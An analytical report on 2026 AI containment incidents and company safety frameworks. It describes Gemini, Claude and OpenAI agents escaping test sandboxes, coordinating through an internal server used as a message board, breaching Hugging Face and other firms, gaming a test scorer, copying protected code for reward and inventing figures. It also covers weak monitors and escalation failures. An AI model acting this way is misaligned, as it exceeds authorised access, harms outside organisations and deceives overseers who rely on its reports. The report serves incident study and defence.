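Google cites its own case as evidence that a model can behave well. It says Gemini stopped each time it recognised that it had entered a real company, and its vice president of security engineering said "the model acted appropriately", according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. But Gemini had already got into the companies' systems when it stopped. Google has not named the version involved.

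Thallam seems right about prevention. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, whatever the models were inclined to do. In the British test, however, the institute had opened the internet connection on purpose. It told the models that several systems were off limits and still recorded 19 actions that it had not authorised. It had not specified how the models could use the internet, which may have contributed. Good security keeps a model away from real systems during a test, but these models will also do work that requires an open connection, and their own judgement matters more there.

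The conditions were also unusual, and the models had instructions to attack. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to break into anything and the normal safeguards are on.

### What Anthropic paused and changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes how the company then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It also paused the riskier training environments for several weeks. By the end of August the tests and most of the training had resumed, though some environments still awaited human review.

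Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to new rules, and says it follows them itself.

| Safeguard | In the Irregular tests | Anthropic's rule since August |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Irregular set it up, and neither company found the open connection | No internet by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation |
| Instructions | Claude was told that it had no internet access, but not where it could look for the flag | State which targets and actions are allowed, as orders ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims |
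| The task | In some runs Claude could not reach its intended target and looked elsewhere | Confirm beforehand that the model can complete the task |
| Monitoring | Mostly automated review of a sample, afterwards | Continuous monitoring that ends the run and alerts a person |

Testers must also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision. The rule on instructions is an easy correction, because an order not to use the internet still makes sense if somebody has left the connection open, whereas a statement that there is no connection becomes false. The check before every evaluation is the closest to the 2012 preference for simple precautions. It would be stronger if software automatically blocked a test from starting whenever the internet was reachable.

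Anthropic had already run a large security campaign in the spring, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its computing clusters began to block outgoing traffic by default. The company says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. The engineers may have carried out the plan well, but the plan left out the places where models ran with the fewest safeguards, which is closer to a conceptual error than to a slip.

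Anthropic had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month from April, partly because several misconfigurations had let graders see the models' reasoning. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments as faulty and brought them back only after fixing them. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that such flaws, which can reward a model for cheating, contributed to its models' behaviour in the tests, though it found no single root cause.

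When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the transcripts of the incidents, the ones that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. A reviewer that relies on the model's own account can repeat the model's mistake, so it is not an independent safeguard. A program that only tests whether the machine can reach the internet avoids this problem because it does not read the reasoning.

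## Warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack

Nobody noticed the open connection in the Irregular tests for months, but OpenAI's staff found signs at least three times between late May and early July 2026 that their agents were escaping the environments meant to contain them. Each time, the work continued or restarted within days.

Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's computer systems and obtained passwords, private data and source code. Each agent was supposed to be taking a hacking test on its own. They seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

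The number of agents and the account of their motive come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. Their assignment did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's investigation and response. What the public knows about the staff's decisions therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and its companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI does not name the people who made the decisions or describe how sure they were in either document.

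### Impossible tasks and a message board

The hacking test, ExploitGym, uses 898 tasks to measure whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox and, as in the Irregular tests, without the usual safeguards against misuse. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from Artifactory, an internal server that was connected to the internet.

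The trouble began with staff mistakes during training in May. Eastland reports in *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face* that two OpenAI employees described the mistakes at a security conference. One task depended on Google Drive files, which an agent without internet access could not open. For another, the team "accidentally forgot" to upload a file. On 12 May a stuck agent left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had the file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board OpenAI had not intended.

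The forgotten file was a slip, and a quick check that each task was possible would probably have caught it. ExploitGym had a similar problem on a larger scale. Its creators had said that some of the tasks might be impossible, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the July attack. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

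(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

### What staff knew on each date

The table follows OpenAI's account of the decisions.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What would happen if nobody decided anything | Who could stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules | The work would continue | OpenAI does not name the team or describe its powers |
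| 27 June | On-call staff investigated an alert and traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board | The run would continue | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. OpenAI does not say whom they advised |
| 4 to 6 July | The server crashed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | The server would stay down | Responders, who took it offline and replaced it |
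| 7 July | Staff had closed the weaknesses they knew of | The tests would presumably stay off | OpenAI does not say who approved the restart |
| 11 to 13 July | Nobody knew that agents were attacking Hugging Face | The attack would continue | Hugging Face, on its own systems |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | The tests would continue | Responders, who began to stop them |

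Responders opened a security incident on the evening of 5 July (all times UTC) and had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours later. They also removed a password that many agents had shared, blocked the weak points they had found, and told the server's manufacturer about the flaw. Tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight that night, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server, and by the following afternoon they had a new message board.

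OpenAI then missed the attack itself. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a worried customer, whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July an alert that seemed unrelated to Hugging Face drew OpenAI's staff to their own agents. They connected the agents to the breach a day later, when they found that the agents held passwords Hugging Face had already cancelled. By then about a week had passed since the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

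Even after the alert on 19 July, about five and a half hours passed before responders began to stop the tests. In the meantime agents read 956 passwords and other secrets from one of OpenAI's storage services.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but it did not mention what staff had seen in May and June. It disclosed those sightings in the August report and admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the companion post, published on the same day, OpenAI wrote that these signals "should have".

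### Why the messages mattered

The technical report covers the restart on 7 July in one sentence. OpenAI says the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time." But on-call staff had recognised the message board on 27 June, eight days before the leaders opened their own incident.

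The messages made the danger much greater than a security team would have expected from a single escaped agent. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If 1,200 agents work separately, about one of them will get out. The chance that at least one finds a way is:

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.70

If the agents can share what they find, one success is enough for all of them. The average number who can get out then rises from about one to about 840, which is 70 per cent of 1,200. (METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board.)

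Rebuilding the server wiped the first message board as a side effect. The agents that built the second board had trained while the first was in use, and OpenAI thinks this training probably made the idea of using the server that way more obvious to them. Responders made a conceptual error by treating the fault as entirely in the server's software, when part of it was in what the models had learned.

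However, the leaders' ignorance of the messages only partly explains the restart. They knew before 7 July that someone had taken administrator control of the server during the tests. According to Eastland, OpenAI also learned from the outage that agents had used the server to reach the internet. This was reason enough to ask whether agents that had broken out once would try again, and two days were probably too short to find out. OpenAI says it did not yet understand what either the messages or the internet access implied.

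### Why the work continued

Status quo bias fits the first two sightings fairly well, because in late May and on 27 June the work would continue unless somebody acted. OpenAI reports that the on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required", which suggests that people needed a reason to stop but not to continue. Samuelson and Zeckhauser warned that people in this situation may not notice they have a choice. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, makes a related criticism in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026). He says that OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start of the test, whereas each new ability or tool an agent acquires should prompt a fresh decision about whether to continue.

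The July restart is harder to explain this way. The crash had already interrupted the tests, and doing nothing would have kept them off. Staff might still have seen running tests as the normal state and the outage as a disturbance, but then the bias is towards the usual routine and not simply towards inaction. A simpler explanation is that they thought they had fixed the fault and had work to finish.

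There is also some evidence for normalisation of deviance. Staff saw agents break the isolation rules in May and again in June. No harm to outsiders came to light, and work continued both times. Staff were also used to models that cheat. OpenAI calls fighting this a "constant effort", and one of its speakers at the conference said that "frontier models really like to cheat". People who see small cheats every day may well come to see a larger one as normal.

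But the explanation holds only if the June responders knew about the May sighting, or at least worked among people who had grown used to such things, and OpenAI does not say whether they did. If the two groups never spoke, each may have made its own mistake for the first time. The July responders also did not act as if the behaviour was normal. They took the server offline within hours and treated the matter as a security incident.

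The best-supported explanation is that OpenAI had no clear way to escalate a concern to someone with the power to act on it. OpenAI acknowledges that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Its remedies include rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart, which suggests that it lacked clear rules on at least some of these. At Minot, too, a supervisor's correct objection went no further than the assistant chief she had told.

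There are two reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. The on-call staff on 27 June found the message board themselves and still advised against stopping, so their judgement failed before any message could get lost. OpenAI also has some interest in this version, because its leaders look better if they never heard of the problem than if they heard and carried on. METR's investigation did not cover the question, so nobody independent has confirmed OpenAI's account.

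Low staffing may be another reason the warnings were missed, though OpenAI does not discuss it. The alert in June, the discovery of the compromised server in July and the alert on 19 July all came on weekends, and the crash happened on the American Independence Day holiday. Fewer people may have been on duty, and the experts who would have understood the agents' messages may have been at home.

### How the warnings looked at the time

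Hindsight bias makes the earlier signs, especially the June alert, look clearer than they were. A security tool had flagged a search of OpenAI's internal network, and staff traced it to a test designed to make models behave like hackers. Such alerts may have been common during these tests, and most were presumably harmless. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff handled that month, which outsiders would most need to know to judge how they responded.

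The May sighting is a little different because, according to OpenAI, agents rarely improvised ways of communicating during training. A rare event is easier to notice, but it may be harder to interpret because nobody has seen where it leads.

It is possible to judge the June advice without using the outcome. Suppose that the staff had thought there was only a 1 in 50 chance that the agents' behaviour would lead to a serious break-in, and that a pause of one day would have let them find and fix the cause. Let C be the cost of the delay and H the harm of a break-in. Pausing is worthwhile if:

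0.02 × H > C

Pausing the tests is worthwhile if a break-in would be more than 50 times as bad as losing a day of testing. Most security managers would probably have accepted in June that it would be, even without foreseeing the Hugging Face attack. The 1 in 50 chance is invented, and the decision to carry on would be much easier to defend if the true chance had seemed closer to 1 in 100,000. But the staff had already established that agents were communicating across a boundary meant to separate them, so they knew the boundary had failed and were uncertain only about the consequences.

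Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to its servers from 13 May. With hindsight, he said that catching this "could've prevented the later incident", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. That may be true, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have seen the activity at the time, so it is evidence of poor monitoring rather than a bad decision. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also describes "warning signs". OpenAI missed some of them altogether, which again suggests poor monitoring, but its staff saw others and did not act on them.

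OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach also calls for some caution. The company improved its monitors using what it had learned from this incident, so they may do less well on the next one.

More facts may emerge. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena. The Decoder reports that METR has also called for companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. METR's proposal focuses on why the models misbehaved. Independent investigators studying why the staff carried on would need to see the June alert alongside the others from that month, and any notes the responders made when they gave their advice.

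### People, models or both

According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), many security experts believe that basic controls could have prevented many of the summer's incidents. On this view, the Hugging Face attack was chiefly a human failure, and the models behaved roughly as one should expect capable hacking software to behave in a poorly secured test environment. Considerable evidence supports this view. OpenAI gave many agents the same password, let them use an internet-connected server, and left these tests out of the monitoring that already covered much of its other work. Its staff then saw agents escaping the test environment, but the tests continued.

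According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. Kai Chen, who leads research on the company's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the failure was "a combination" of models improving faster than expected and internal factors that the company could change. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, also cites experts who saw gaps in safety, security, monitoring and alignment.

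The best evidence for OpenAI's view is that the agents found other holes within a day of the July repair, in which staff had closed the ones they knew of. If the models had been indifferent to getting out, the same repair might have lasted for months. Poor network security also does not explain why some agents carried on after recognising that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, while others who saw the message board refused to take part.

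The staff were also partly responsible for the models' behaviour. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing it, received a good score after getting into the place where the original was stored and copying it. The people who designed the scoring had not noticed that it could reward this. "Alignment failure" and "human failure" therefore overlap, because a flaw in training is also a mistake that people made, though an earlier and less visible one.

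It is more useful to treat the disagreement as one about remedies. A sandbox with no way out would have prevented the attack whatever the models were inclined to do, and models that stopped when a task proved impossible would have been much safer even in a bad sandbox. OpenAI could not be sure of having either in July. Keeping the tests off until somebody had worked out how so many agents had learned the same trick would have been easier, because it needed no new technology. Better human decisions were therefore the easiest way to prevent this attack, although they may not be the most important thing to fix before models become more capable.

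### A rule that changes the default

OpenAI has since connected its monitors to a system that aims to alert security and research staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity being detected. The most relevant change is that, for the most serious alerts, the company expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

In June, the on-call staff apparently asked whether anything required them to stop, and they decided that nothing did. The new rule would instead have required them to show that the alarm was false, which they could not have done because they had already confirmed that the agents were using the server as a message board. On 19 July, the rule would have called for a pause within about an hour, but the actual response took more than five hours.

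The rule has two gaps. It applies only to the most severe alerts, so someone first has to classify an alert as severe, and the June alert might not have qualified. OpenAI is developing a list of triggers that should help, since the list includes attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. The rule also relies on staff to carry out the pause. CyberScoop writes that unresolved problems will pause the work automatically, but OpenAI says only that responders are expected to pause it, and that it is working on software to end a test when nobody answers an alert. Until that software is ready, the rule is a procedural safeguard that people can work around, most easily by deciding too quickly that an alarm is false.

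OpenAI has also promised to decide who may approve a restart. The technical report contains only a plan for this. When OpenAI published the report, it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early warning signs.

### What happened after the repairs

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new way for employees to report such cases. Any employee can flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams, who assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complicated cases, which usually involve other organisations, can take longer. An employee who thinks the public should know about a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

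The right of appeal is the part of the process most likely to have helped in June, because it lets a worried employee take a concern past the first person who disagrees. But the process governs what OpenAI tells the public, not whether a run should stop. Six business days is also longer than the four days the agents took to go from the restart to the attack. The process can help staff stop something dangerous only if the teams that receive a report also use the faster alert system.

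The six cases, the earliest from October 2025, suggest that staff had been dealing with, or overlooking, similar behaviour for some time. In some, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. In another, a model looked for leaked passwords online and invented earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. Fried and Sabin do not report when OpenAI's staff first noticed each case, so it is unclear from the list whether staff had grown used to such behaviour.

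OpenAI made these disclosures voluntarily, and no industry-wide standard required them. But according to The Straits Times, it has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them. On 28 July OpenAI described a small number of cases in which its models had used other people's accounts. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The two figures do not count quite the same thing, but the July statement clearly gave a poor idea of what a fuller search would find.

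On 20 September, after two months of security work, a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. The same kind of error had exposed the Irregular tests. OpenAI contained the incident and paused the training of its most capable models.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI blocked internet access from its training environments, then set teams of its own agents to break out of them and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. In July, staff had repaired the known weaknesses and turned the tests back on two days after opening the incident, apparently without trying to find out what else an agent could do. The September pause lasted 11 days and included that search.

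OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, groups the agents' discoveries during the exercise under three headings: escapes from strengthened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The internal team had seen the last two in May. It is reassuring that OpenAI found these weaknesses in a deliberate exercise, but such a search cannot establish that none remain.

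Outsiders have checked only part of this. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, which matters because the 30-minute rule works only if a monitor raises an alert. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

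On the evidence so far, OpenAI has improved its response more than its prevention. Agents still got out in September, but this time the company paused its training and looked for further weaknesses before restarting. A harder test will be an ambiguous alert during an important training run, when nothing has crashed, no outsider has complained and stopping would be expensive. The alert on 27 June was probably similar. The public may never hear about the next one unless someone at OpenAI decides to report it.

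## Company safety frameworks and who may change them

OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers one team's response to one alert. A safety framework does a similar job for a whole company by setting the tests and protections a model needs before training or release continues. It is the kind of bureaucracy discussed in the 2012 argument, on the largest scale. Unlike nurses or airmen, the people who run the company can rewrite a rule that gets in their way and then follow the new version.

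Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

### From a threshold to a decision

Anthropic's rule on known types of chemical and biological weapon shows the usual sequence:

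1. The company describes a dangerous ability in advance, called a capability threshold. Here it is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
2. Staff test new models to see whether any of them has reached the threshold.
3. If one has, or if staff cannot tell, the company puts certain protections around it. These include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, checks on the users who get exemptions, and security against theft of the model.
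4. Named people decide whether to go ahead. Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), they are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They then report to the board and to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The tests are the weakest step in these frameworks. Anthropic (2026) admits that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. It adds that passing them does not show the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

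Deciding whether a threshold has been reached therefore takes judgement, and the people who decide know what the consequences would be. If reaching a threshold triggers very expensive protections or even a pause, the company has an incentive not to declare that it has reached one. Williams and Freund list this incentive among the reasons for Anthropic's latest rewrite of its framework. Staff could complete every required step and still get round the rule by judging that the threshold had not been reached.

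Amending the rule is the more open way to get around it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who apply the rule, also propose changes to it, but the board must approve them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new version, with a list of the differences, by the day it takes effect. The Trust cannot veto amendments, but it can veto decisions to go ahead that depend heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway.

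### Why companies promise in advance

A company that commits to a safety threshold in advance makes part of the decision before it has a finished model waiting for launch. Once a model is ready, launching it is the default, and status quo bias, hope and the fear of rivals all favour going ahead. With a written threshold, managers need a reason to break the rule rather than a reason to stop. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares this to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices reach a preset level so that nobody has to decide in a panic.

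The comparison fails in two ways. Deciding whether a capability threshold has been reached takes judgement, unlike reading a share price. A company can also amend its own framework at any time, while traders can't amend the exchange's rules during a crash. The company's promise to follow its framework restrains it only as far as breaking or changing that promise would have consequences it wants to avoid, such as staff resigning or lawmakers taking notice.

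If nobody could change a safety framework, its mistakes would be permanent. When Anthropic wrote the first version of its framework in 2023, language models were little more than chat programs. They now browse the web, run code and work through long tasks on their own, and some of the original thresholds were probably set in the wrong place.

### The pause that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In the slightly more guarded original text, quoted by PC Gamer, the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models outgrow the company's ability to follow its safety procedures.

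Version 3.0, published on 24 February, removed the commitment. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its fuller explanation, the company argued that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements. A report by the research organisation RAND had called the highest level of security against model theft "currently not possible".

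Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of rivals, such as keeping its existing protections, from what it recommends to the whole industry but doesn't promise to do alone. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls public goals and not hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor that has one can make a good case that the risk is contained. An amendment in April clarified that the company may also pause in other circumstances.

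The old promise also depended on rivals. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent ones. The larger change is that Anthropic used to start with strict protections and needed a reason to relax them, whereas now it starts with looser ones and needs strong evidence about its competitors to tighten them. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either condition for tightening them is met. Uncertainty about rivals therefore leaves the loose rule in force, where it used to leave the strict one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments give a reason to expect this change of default to matter even if the options are the same.

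Promises that depend on what others do can also fail if companies expect each other to be careless. If each company is willing to be careful only when all the others are, then universal care is stable, but so is universal carelessness, because no company has a reason to go first.

Critics objected most to the loss of trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and they worry that other companies will weaken theirs without offering anything in return. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports.

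Still, Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to the change but came to accept it, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They prefer a company that admits its limits to one that leaves in place a promise it would not honour. Their most useful suggestion is that Anthropic could have promised more things that don't depend on its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Competition is a poor reason to avoid commitments this easy to keep, though it may explain why a company won't stop alone.

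### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2025) reported that this could extend to models posing a "critical risk", whereas OpenAI had previously said it would not release anything above "medium". Safety experts were divided, and some praised the company for publishing the update at all.

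The reasoning behind the clause has some merit, because a second source of a dangerous ability probably adds less harm than the first. But several companies can reason the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first unsafe release creates 10 units of risk and each later one adds 1. If five more companies each made such a release, the total would rise from 10 to 15. The protection OpenAI's proviso offers depends on how the company's own managers read it, since a strict reading would rule out all five releases, while a reading that bans only noticeable increases would allow them all.

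### When changing a rule is learning

Anthropic amended its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, including five times in 2026. Not all of the amendments loosened the policy. An April 2026 amendment, for example, gave the Trust the power to demand outside review of a risk report.

Some amendments followed lapses the company documented itself. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. Some tests also left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. The tests in one field were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk from each lapse to be minimal.

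Running the tests three days late probably did no harm. The missing techniques were more serious, because if a test underestimates a model, every later step can go untriggered without anybody noticing. Anthropic said it would track such gaps from then on. It responded to the late tests by extending the interval from three months to six, saying that haste had made the testing worse. That reason is plausible, but normalisation of deviance also tends to begin with relaxing a rule after a harmless breach. At Minot and NASA, however, people drifted away from the rule, whereas Anthropic published the change and its reason, which gave outsiders a chance to object.

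In May 2025, the same month it first activated one of its security standards, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to protect its models from theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that at this level of capability the danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little risk. This may well be right, but the argument would have been more convincing a year earlier.

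The second concerned AI that does AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write a detailed case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

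Models now reach that threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research doubles the rate of progress. Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. If developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and also get 3 times as much out of it, the combined gain is a factor of 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

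9 × 9 = 81

In July the company added that a steady rate of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. It wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved hard to define.

When judging a change to a safety framework, it helps to ask whether the reason for it concerns the danger or the burden of the precaution, and whether anyone could already see which model it would affect. Anthropic's reasons for ending the pause were weak by this standard, since they were mostly about competitors, governments and feasibility, and it did not claim that the models had become safer. The timing was better, because Anthropic made the change before reaching the highest levels. Anthropic had technical reasons for redefining the research threshold, but did so just as the old one was about to apply.

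Rewriting a safety framework at a bad time does not by itself prove that a company is weakening it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, when it had preliminary evidence that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. But the measures it announced at the same time were stricter and expensive. They included monitoring that adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

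### A release that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what its instructions authorised. On 18 November OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

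In April 2025 OpenAI had released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, despite its testers' doubts, because its test results looked good. This time OpenAI gave a bad result about a model's behaviour more weight than a launch date. It is much less clear that a written rule made the difference. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability, including biology and chemistry, but the reported fault was in the model's conduct. Managers may have stopped the release on their own judgement, which would be to their credit but would be little evidence that the framework works.

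They also made the decision shortly after the incident of 20 September, when OpenAI had already paused training and its safety record was in the news. Public attention makes it easier to stop. Even so, if a model exceeds its authority in tests, that is a good reason to wait, whether or not releasing it would have done any harm.

### Safety cases

On the day of that report, OpenAI proposed a stricter requirement that would apply earlier in development. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use to show that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that an argument about AI can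 yet be as rigorous as one about an aircraft, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the documents would cover:

- **Alignment:** developers clean up training tasks that reward cheating, keep graders from seeing the model's reasoning, and track whether the model recognises that it is in a test.
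- **Containment:** they have versions of the model attack its own sandbox during training, and fix what those attacks reveal.
- **Monitoring:** they watch runs live and store records in a form that nobody can alter.

Several senior managers, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on a Chinese technology site. Any one of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The automatic pause would fix a weakness in OpenAI's August rule, which relies on staff to pause runs.

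A safety case is better suited than a checklist to catching conceptual errors, because it sets out the whole argument in writing and critics can attack its assumptions. In Ord and colleagues' formula, the safety case is A, the argument that might be wrong. But a manager with a veto does a different job from a red team, which tries to prove the argument wrong. If the reviewers all trust the same sandbox, their separate vetoes may add little protection.

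The proposal would also hold the managers accountable for safety cases and incidents in their performance reviews. This gives them a personal reason to care, but it could backfire if the company judges them by the number of incidents, since they would gain by classifying incidents as minor. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge whether the manager disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, rather than how things turned out. This is also the remedy for outcome bias.

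The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but everyone involved belongs to OpenAI or its parent.

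### Who outside the company can say no

Outsiders have gained more access to the companies in 2026 but very little power to stop them.

| Outside check | Can an outsider stop the work? | What outsiders see | What is enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's risk reports | No, but reviewers can publish criticism | Almost the whole report | Anthropic's own policy, which its board can amend |
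| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | No | What an employee can see | A public promise |
| California and New York laws, EU code of practice | Not through the duty to publish | Published frameworks, and some reports on risk | The duty to have a framework and publish it |
| White House accord | No | What the company's outside auditor examines | Nothing in law |

Reviewers of Anthropic's reports must have no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and the Trust must approve them. But a full review is compulsory only if a report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out a lot of important information, or if the Trust asks for one. The board normally gets the report after the executives have approved it. Reviewers receive it within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so their judgement normally comes after the decision, although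 Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

Embedded evaluators would see more, and sooner. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Amodei cites bank supervision as a model, but Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have three things the plan lacks: pay that does not come from the bank, a known sequence of warnings and orders, and the power to act, for example by freezing a product. In their view, an evaluator without these is closer to an auditor.

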